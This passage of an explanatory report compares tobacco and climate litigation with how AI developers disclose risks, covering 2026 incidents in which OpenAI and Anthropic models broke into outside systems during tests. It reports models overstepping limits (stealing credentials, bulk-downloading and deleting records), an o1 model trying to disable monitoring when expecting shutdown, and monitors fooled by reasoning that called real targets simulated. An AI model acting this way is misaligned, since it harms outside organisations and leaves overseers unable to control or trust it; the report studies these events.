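The government initially sought $280 billion of the companies' past profits. In February 2005, during the trial, an appeals court ruled that the government could not recover them under RICO because the provision it was using lets a court prevent future violations, not punish past ones. According to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*, the government then asked for $130 billion over 25 years to help people stop smoking, and later cut its total demand to $14.5 billion. Kessler refused to order a national programme to help smokers quit, a public education campaign or a monitor to restructure the companies.

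Kessler's orders aimed at future conduct. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", required the companies to publish corrections, and made them share marketing data with the government. They also had to keep documents from US smoking and health lawsuits public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The companies said the 1998 settlement already restrained them. Kessler replied that they had not fully complied with it, that parts of it were about to expire, and that it did not bind Altria, Philip Morris's parent, or BAT's British subsidiary.

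In 2009 the appeals court upheld most of the judgment. It dismissed the case against the two trade organisations, which by then existed only to wind up their affairs, and sent four points in the orders back to Kessler.

The companies fought longest over the wording of the corrections. Kessler's order would have made them announce that a federal court had ruled that they "deliberately deceived the American public". The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the companies in court, argued that the law does not require businesses to brand themselves as liars. The Foundation reports in *United States v. Philip Morris USA* that the appeals court overturned this wording in 2015 but rejected the companies' objection to saying that they had intentionally designed cigarettes to maximise addiction. In 2017 the court approved milder introductions. The statements in Wigmore's *RICO Decision Against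 the Tobacco Companies* begin by saying that a federal court had ordered the companies to make them.

The corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. They first appeared eleven years after the judgment and 63 years after the Frank Statement, when many of the smokers the companies had misled were already dead.

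### Climate deception suits

Nine states and dozens of cities and counties have sued energy companies in state courts over damage from climate change, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*. Most of these suits resemble the states' tobacco cases of the 1990s. Local governments say the companies knew their products would change the climate, hid or misrepresented the danger, and should help pay for the resulting floods, fires and heat. None of the suits had reached trial by August 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*.

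The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in April 2018 on claims including public nuisance, trespass, conspiracy and violations of state consumer protection law. The companies deny wrongdoing. Their main defence, which does not depend on what they knew, is that federal law overrides any state claim for harm from emissions that cross state and national borders, because the Clean Air Act governs emissions and the federal government conducts foreign policy.

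Courts have disagreed about this, largely because they disagree about whether the suits concern deception or emissions.

| Court | Date | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit | 2021 | New York City's suit could not proceed, because global warming is unsuited to state law |
| Hawaii Supreme Court | 2023 | Honolulu's suit could proceed |
| Colorado Supreme Court | 12 May 2025 | Boulder's suit could proceed, by 5 votes to 2 |
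| Maryland Supreme Court | 24 March 2026 | Suits by Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County could not proceed |

In Colorado, Justice Richard Gabriel wrote that a lawsuit is not regulation just because it might change how companies behave. Justice Carlos Samour dissented and predicted "regulatory chaos" if every local government could sue, as Colorado Politics' *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies* (2026) reported.

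The Maryland court rejected the local governments' description of their case and decided that they were trying to regulate conduct outside Maryland. It also held that their claims failed under Maryland law, regardless of federal law, because the companies had no duty to "warn the entire human race" about climate change. Justice Gould added that no single sale of fuel creates a foreseeable risk to any identifiable person. Mondaq's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Of State Climate Change Suits* notes that the state-law ruling ends the Maryland cases even if the US Supreme Court rules for Boulder.

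Gould's objection reflects a difference between oil and tobacco. A fire in Colorado cannot be linked to particular barrels of oil the way a smoker's lung cancer can be linked to cigarettes that particular companies sold. Boulder is also asking for damages, so it has to connect the companies' conduct to its own costs. The government in the tobacco racketeering case did not have to show that the fraud caused a particular injury.

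### Boulder's case at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear the companies' appeal and added the question of whether it has the power to hear the case at such an early stage. The Trump administration supports the companies. The court heard arguments on 5 October without Justice Samuel Alito, who gave no reason for not taking part. A 4–4 tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

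The companies rely on earlier pollution cases. In one, the Supreme Court held that people harmed by water pollution from another state could sue under the law of the state where the pollution began, but not under their own state's law. The companies say Colorado law cannot apply because Colorado is where the harm occurred. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, answered that the companies could sell as much fuel as they liked, provided consumers were properly informed about its effects. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said that the court's precedents made interstate pollution a federal matter. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to the suits over tobacco and opioids, calling it "chapter three", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*.

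Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the possible outcomes on the blog Legal Planet. He thinks Boulder has the better case. A broad ruling for the companies could end several dozen suits. A narrower one might bar claims about out-of-state emissions but let Boulder continue with claims about deceptive marketing in Colorado. The court could also decide that it has no power to hear the case yet, and the case would return to the Colorado courts.

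The decision was still pending on 20 November 2026, when Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026) discussed its likely effects in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*. They also noted that two federal district courts had struck down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, another attempt to make companies liable for emissions. CBS News expects a ruling by the summer of 2027. Republicans in Congress have introduced a bill that would shield fossil fuel companies from all climate liability.

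If ExxonMobil and Suncor lose, Boulder's case will move to discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents. If they win a broad ruling, the case will end before they have to hand any over.

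## What AI developers know about risks and what they disclose

The internal papers of cigarette makers and Exxon took decades to reach the public. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. They reported one incident within days and others only after months. Both companies also publish test results on dangers that nobody has yet observed. They are more open than Reynolds or Brown & Williamson were, but they still decide what to test, which incidents to describe and how much outsiders may see.

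### Observed harms and forecast harms

Some harms from AI have already happened. Models have entered computer systems without permission, and parents have sued over the deaths of children who had confided in chatbots. Other harms are forecasts, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or people losing control of a very capable system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, notes that experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are. No developer is known to have conclusive findings about those harms that outsiders lack, whereas Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive.

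AI developers see the evidence of a model's risks first, because they test the model before releasing it and hold the records of what it did. Academics could check Exxon's climate projections because they used similar models and the same physics, but nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model unless the company allows it. AI developers' control over evidence is therefore closer to that of the cigarette makers, who had private nicotine studies, than to Exxon's.

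### What system cards disclose

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, including some unflattering ones. Bommasani and colleagues quote several examples. In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI reported that when tests led the model to expect a shutdown, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three months later it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

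OpenAI and Google have published warnings about their own models unlike anything a cigarette maker volunteered. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks.

But the developer writes the card, chooses the tests and sets the thresholds. It is also hard to hold a company to a phrase such as "cannot rule out", because the company could use it whether it strongly suspects danger or is only being cautious.

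Companies usually publish cards when they release a model, so the cards can miss models used only internally. Several models in the 2026 incidents were internal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes that breach mainly to an internal-only research model. The model that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal was also internal and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. One model in Anthropic's incidents was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release.

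Tests can also miss problems in models that have system cards. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as it found in its 2026 incidents, although its earlier system cards had described milder forms. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect a test, so a good result may not predict how a model behaves in use. A developer whose tests miss a danger has made a mistake, but it did not know about the danger and is not hiding it.

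### Four disclosures in 2026

Incident reports fill some of the gaps in system cards. The table covers cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached external systems during training or testing. "Company aware" is the date staff identified the incident, which could be months after the company's logs recorded it.

The dates for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later assessment that added a fourth case. The dates for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, come from OpenAI's first statement on the breach (2026) and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The fullest source for the Medicare portal is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

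| Developer and target | Event | Company aware | Target told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outside organisations | January | August | Before publication | September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one had not responded | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
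| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |

OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after identifying it. Anthropic took six days to publish its first three incidents. The Medicare breach stayed private for six weeks after OpenAI's staff had documented it, so OpenAI had foreknowledge during that time by the definition applied to tobacco and oil companies. Wakeham's memo on carcinogens stayed private for far longer, 27 years, and nobody has reported any injury from the Medicare breach.

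Most of the delay in the Anthropic cases, and more than half of it in the Medicare case, came before anyone at the company knew about the incidents. The incidents were in the logs, but staff had not found them. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models had entered noticed the intrusions at the time.

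An unread log is an even weaker form of company knowledge than a memo by one chemist. It is also convenient for the company, which can record everything, read little and truthfully say that it did not know. In the tobacco racketeering case, the appeals court held that reckless disregard for the truth was enough for fraud. That principle concerns public statements, so it might apply to a developer that assured people its tests were sealed off without having checked.

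Anthropic first ran an automated search of 141,006 test runs, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic reviewed using its own model, Claude. The wider search found no further cases as severe as the first four.

That result depends on how well a model can judge the records of similar models. Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the old transcripts and found that those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning repeatedly described the target as simulated and the monitors accepted this.

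Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first appeared more than two months before the attack. Even so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

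The evidence that OpenAI overlooked these signs comes from its own technical report, published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. By contrast, the public learned what Philip Morris's laboratory had found only through a liability trial.

### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions, including one about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model gained unauthorised access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

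OpenAI's models had also retrieved data from three other Australian public bodies, two of them run by states. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports the company's account of each. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the models tried and failed to get round access controls, and the data they did download appear to have been public already.

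TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's first notice, from 18 June in universal time to 10 September in Australian time. With both dates in Australian time, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI's staff had documented the breach by 12 August, so the company knew about it for at least 29 days before giving notice.

OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). That plausibly explains part of the month, since the company was reviewing a vast number of runs. But three days after identifying its own incidents, Anthropic told its partner and the organisations it could reach, before it had finished investigating.

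OpenAI also had an easy opportunity to speak up sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and neither mentioned the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether anyone had told Altman. The security team's knowledge of the breach does not establish that he knew, and the tobacco case raises the same problem.

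Nine days later, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. It wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. In its statement at the end of September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It may have learned more in the meantime, but a security team that relied on the email would have underestimated the problem.

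The government caused some of the later delay. Services Australia read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement, so by then officials as well as the company were trying to control the timing of disclosure. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

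Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not attend, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have told those affected much earlier. No head of an American cigarette company made a comparable concession in the first decades after 1954.

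By mid-September OpenAI was promising to make incidents public within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email. But the company still decides when an incident is ready, so the deadlines restrict it less than they seem to.

### When the first account is too kind

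Anthropic's July report was quick and detailed, but it contained reassurances that the company later withdrew. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It also expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped once there was evidence that the target was real.

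Anthropic then reran parts of the incidents many times, changing the information the models saw. In the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs that the target was real did little to change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The newest model, which had stopped in July, carried on in most of the reruns, so its stopping in July may have been luck. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they had written.

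The later account also made one breach look worse. In July Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic now added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated copy of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company said it could not be sure how far such a simulation predicted real-world behaviour.

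Tobacco companies kept publicly denying the link between smoking and cancer that their own chemists accepted. Anthropic corrected itself within about two months and published evidence against its first explanation. But the company had found that evidence itself, and nobody outside Anthropic had yet checked the new explanation.

Other incidents may still be private. Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research. He suspected that several leading AI companies had missed incidents or kept them private. He offered no proof, but the published cases cannot disprove this, because they include only what a company or government chose to announce.

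### Meta's research on young users and lawsuits over chatbots

The closest match to the tobacco pattern involves an AI developer's older business, social media. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave internal research to US regulators and *The Wall Street Journal*. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that researchers had put the question to girls who already had such problems, and that on most other subjects more struggling girls said Instagram helped them than said it hurt. In 2023 dozens of US states sued Meta, alleging that it had misled the public about the dangers to young users.

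Like Reynolds with Rodgman's reports, Meta had studied a possible harm and published little of what it found. But Meta's evidence was weaker. Rodgman had found known carcinogens in the smoke, whereas the girls were reporting how they felt, which cannot establish that Instagram caused the harm. The research also concerned a social network, so it shows little about how Meta handles evidence on its AI models.

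Lawsuits over chatbots more directly raise the question of what developers knew. In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI after his suicide. They alleged that the company's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility.

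These are allegations, and one user's death cannot show how often a product harms people. But if the Raines are right about the flags, the company's systems recorded warning signs that no employee acted on. Its lawyers would then find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable than Brown & Williamson's would have in 1954. Discovery in these suits could bring out internal documents, as it did in the tobacco cases.

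### Employees who want to speak

Merrell Williams had to copy Brown & Williamson's papers in secret, and the law firm that had employed him sued him. AI companies have also used legal terms to discourage former staff from speaking. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known of it. OpenAI then released former employees from the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

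The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using such agreements to block criticism about risk, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

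California adopted part of this in a law that Newsom signed in September 2025. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the larger developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside the safety teams, or one worried about a lesser harm, may not be protected.

Anthropic went beyond this for one investigation. In its agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it allowed its employees to share confidential information about the 2026 incidents. This helps the people METR interviews, but Anthropic decided whether to grant the permission and set the period at eight weeks, with an option to extend.

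### The California Report's lesson from oil

Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with both tobacco and oil, but say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives. They conclude from the tobacco case that companies should have to disclose their internal risk assessments and that outsiders must be able to check them. They conclude from the oil case that third-party assessment could have realigned the industry's incentives by rewarding energy companies that innovated responsibly and giving policymakers better evidence.

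This description of the oil industry is too strong in two places. It calls the companies' internal evidence conclusive, but Exxon's staff told managers in 1982 that there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun. It also reports the share of projections that matched later temperatures, 63 to 83%, as if it were the accuracy of the modelling.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders' assessments of the climate did not stop Mobil from paying for advertorials that stressed uncertainty two years after the IPCC had detected a human influence. Mobil had the same reasons to oppose the Kyoto treaty after the IPCC's assessment as before it. An assessor with access to company files might have published what Exxon's own scientists thought, which would have made Lee Raymond's dismissal of climate models in 1999 more embarrassing. That would have made misleading people riskier for the company,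 but it would not have made carbon emissions less profitable.

The tobacco case supports the proposal better, because some of the evidence, such as Brown & Williamson's nicotine research, existed only inside the companies. An assessor with a legal right to see the files could have obtained it, while one who depended on the company's goodwill would have been no better off than the Surgeon General's committee, which never received it.

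OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the 2026 Hugging Face breach, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The behaviour behind the attack had appeared in May, and OpenAI had missed its warning signs in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI covered that earlier period in its own report, so the outside groups could not check the events that mattered most for establishing what it knew and when.

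Anthropic gave METR wider access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts to hand over, before METR had reported anything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had also reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. These cases are good evidence that outside assessment uncovers things a company has missed, but weaker evidence that it changes incentives, because Anthropic and OpenAI both invited METR in after the damage and agreed the terms.

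OpenAI and Anthropic each looked for past intrusions only after someone else's discovery prompted them to. After Hugging Face reported an attack in July, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and found the Australian breaches. Anthropic began its own review two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and found intrusions that had gone unnoticed since January.

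## Why AI developers warn of dangers while competing to build

Unlike the cigarette makers, the heads of several AI companies warn the public that their products could cause a catastrophe, yet they go on to train more powerful ones. There are three main explanations. The warnings may be a strategy that serves the companies' interests. They may be sincere, but competition may keep any one company from slowing down alone. Or the company heads may mean what they say, while investors and revenue determine what their companies do. Each explanation implies different conditions under which a company would give up something valuable.

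### What the companies have said

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI research might soon be largely automated, with "a real risk" that progress would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

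The letter soon had more than 1,200 signers, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count in which the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The staff totals are approximate because they come from LinkedIn. The organisers also seem to have focused on senior people.

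Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

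On 30 November Amodei called for legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, audits and government power to block a release. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report.

AI company leaders differ on whether the industry should or will slow down. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes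 Three-Step Plan*.

### Warnings as a strategy

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts the AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel. The cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, whereas AI executives point to harm that may come later. In spring 2023, European lawmakers were negotiating the EU's AI Act and worrying about discrimination, false information and deepfakes when the company heads warned of extinction. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated their words and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

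He also points out that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that there was too little evidence to blame their products for addiction. Google owns YouTube, so it has cast doubt on harm from an existing product while the head of its AI laboratory has warned of future harm from AI.

The order of events in 2023 does not prove that the warnings changed European policy. Kayser-Bril notes that American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but those papers came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials may have changed their minds because the technology had changed. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan, and thinks it more likely that each saw how well the message worked.

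*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) applies a similar argument to safety tests. Companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they also call them "nascent" and give that as a reason for lawmakers to wait. Together, these claims make self-regulation look sufficient and binding rules look premature. The TIRC's promises of research were convenient in the same way, but the TIRC avoided the relevant experiments, whereas AI developers run the tests. Yew and Judge describe how companies can use the tests, whatever their motive, and do not claim that the tests fail to protect anyone.

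A warning can also serve as advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling investors that the model is very capable. Anthropic had already confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share offering when Amodei published his September essay, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei published his second essay eleven days later.

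Finally, strict rules can protect the companies that already lead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption from competition law "sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Philip Morris's support for the 2009 tobacco law is a precedent for a leading company backing regulation of its own industry.

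However, Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings help the companies escape binding rules, while Sacks thinks they help the companies obtain such rules. If a request for voluntary rules counts as evasion and a request for binding ones counts as capture, no conduct could clear a company of the charge of acting strategically. It is more useful to ask whom a particular rule would burden most. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This would most affect a company like Anthropic, whose models write over 80% of its new code, and would barely affect a start-up that adapts someone else's model. Audits would burden small developers more than large ones, if the law covered small developers.

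The waiting period could still benefit a leading company, because it would also slow the companies trying to catch up. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company would say this whether it wanted to protect its position or sincerely feared losing it.

### Why a worried company might not slow down alone

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Kayser-Bril takes this as a sign that the executives who signed had another purpose. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead instead argues that no company paused because none could be confident the others would follow.

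A game with two firms shows how this could happen. Suppose they share a market that yields $10 billion in profit. If they develop AI at the same speed, each earns $5 billion. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns $8 billion and the other $2 billion. A disaster would cost each firm $20 billion, and its probability is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. The expected loss for each firm is therefore $1 billion, $3 billion or $4 billion. Subtracting it from profit gives these results, in billions of dollars:

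| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −1 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the position the letter's signers describe. Neither firm in the example is lying about the danger, and each firm's payoffs include the full cost of a disaster to itself.

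The result depends on how much a disaster would cost. Racing adds $3 billion in profit whatever the other firm does. It raises the risk by 10 percentage points if the other firm slows down and by 5 points if the other firm races. A firm therefore gains by racing against a rival that slows down only if a disaster would cost less than $30 billion (3 ÷ 0.10), and against a rival that races only if it would cost less than $60 billion (3 ÷ 0.05). Between those figures, each firm wants to slow down if the other does and to race if the other does. If a disaster would cost $40 billion, for example, each firm gets $3 billion if both slow down, while a firm that races alone gets $2 billion.

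Anthropic described a preference of this kind in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Reliable checks would be enough to hold together an agreement among companies with this preference. Companies that would lose less than $30 billion in a disaster would break the agreement unless someone punished them.

The model does not easily explain why a company that truly fears extinction would race. Such a company would value the loss at far more than $60 billion and would stop on its own. Racing makes sense for it only if it thinks its own restraint would hardly change the risk. If slowing down alone lowered the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point, racing would still be the better choice unless the company valued the loss at more than $30 trillion. Anthropic also warns that a slowdown which lets the least cautious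 companies catch up "could leave everyone less safe". If that is right, no loss is large enough to justify stopping alone. But the belief is convenient, and each company can hold it about itself, though they cannot all be the most careful.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes Amodei as calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and AI can be made safe. Someone who accepts these premises can warn of AI's dangers and build it without contradiction. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, disagrees about how long safety research will take and thinks years of slowdown are necessary.

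### Adding a binding rule

Suppose a government now imposes a $3 billion fine on any firm that races. In the original example, the payoff from racing falls from 5 to 2 if the other firm slows down, and from 1 to −2 if the other firm races. Slowing down is then better in both cases, so both firms slow down and get 4 each instead of 1. A sincere firm would therefore lobby for a rule that restricts its own behavior.

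The rule has to be enforceable. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the expected fine would be $1.5 billion. Each firm would then slow down if it expected the other to, but race if it expected the other to race. This is an argument for putting evaluators inside the companies. The rule also has to cover both firms. If it restricted only A, B would race, and A would get −1 instead of the 1 it got with no rule. American companies have the same worry about Chinese ones.

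*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies a different game, in which one company builds a general-purpose system and specialists adapt it for particular uses. A suitable safety standard for both the company and the specialists acts as a commitment device and improves safety and performance. A weak standard that applies only to the specialists can make the product less safe than it would be with no regulation. These results, like the two-firm example, depend on assumptions about costs, which nobody has measured for real AI companies.

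### Sincere people in commercial companies

An AI company's staff may fully believe their warnings while revenue targets and shareholders determine how fast the company builds. Exxon's advertisements contradicted its scientists, whereas the leaders of AI companies share their scientists' alarm, at least in public. But those leaders also have to raise enormous sums of money. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

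The gap between staff opinion and company conduct seems to be widening. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of the report. Even Anthropic's safety policy came with a commercial reassurance in 2023, when the company said the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude" (quoted in Yew and Judge).

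This explanation is less hopeful than the two-firm game, in which a trapped company would welcome a rule that released it from the race. A company motivated by revenue might praise regulation in general but resist any rule that reduced its sales, even if its rivals had to obey the same rule.

### What the companies gave up

Spoken warnings cost little, so the explanations are easier to tell apart by what companies did.

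| Explanation | Restraint to expect | Attitude to binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Cheap and well publicised | Support for rules that cost rivals more |
| Competition | Little, unless the company has a lead or can check its rivals | Support for rules that cover everyone |
| Commercial pressure | Only as much as sales can bear; promises weaken when they become expensive | General support, but resistance to costly rules |

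In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The competition explanation predicts this, since a company with a lead can slow down without falling behind. Commercial pressure would also explain the change. The strategy explanation fits less well, because a company that used safety promises purely as advertising had little reason to withdraw one publicly before it had to keep it.

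Anthropic held back a powerful model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches. But withholding Mythos also advertised the company's strength, because in April it publicised the model's ability to find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

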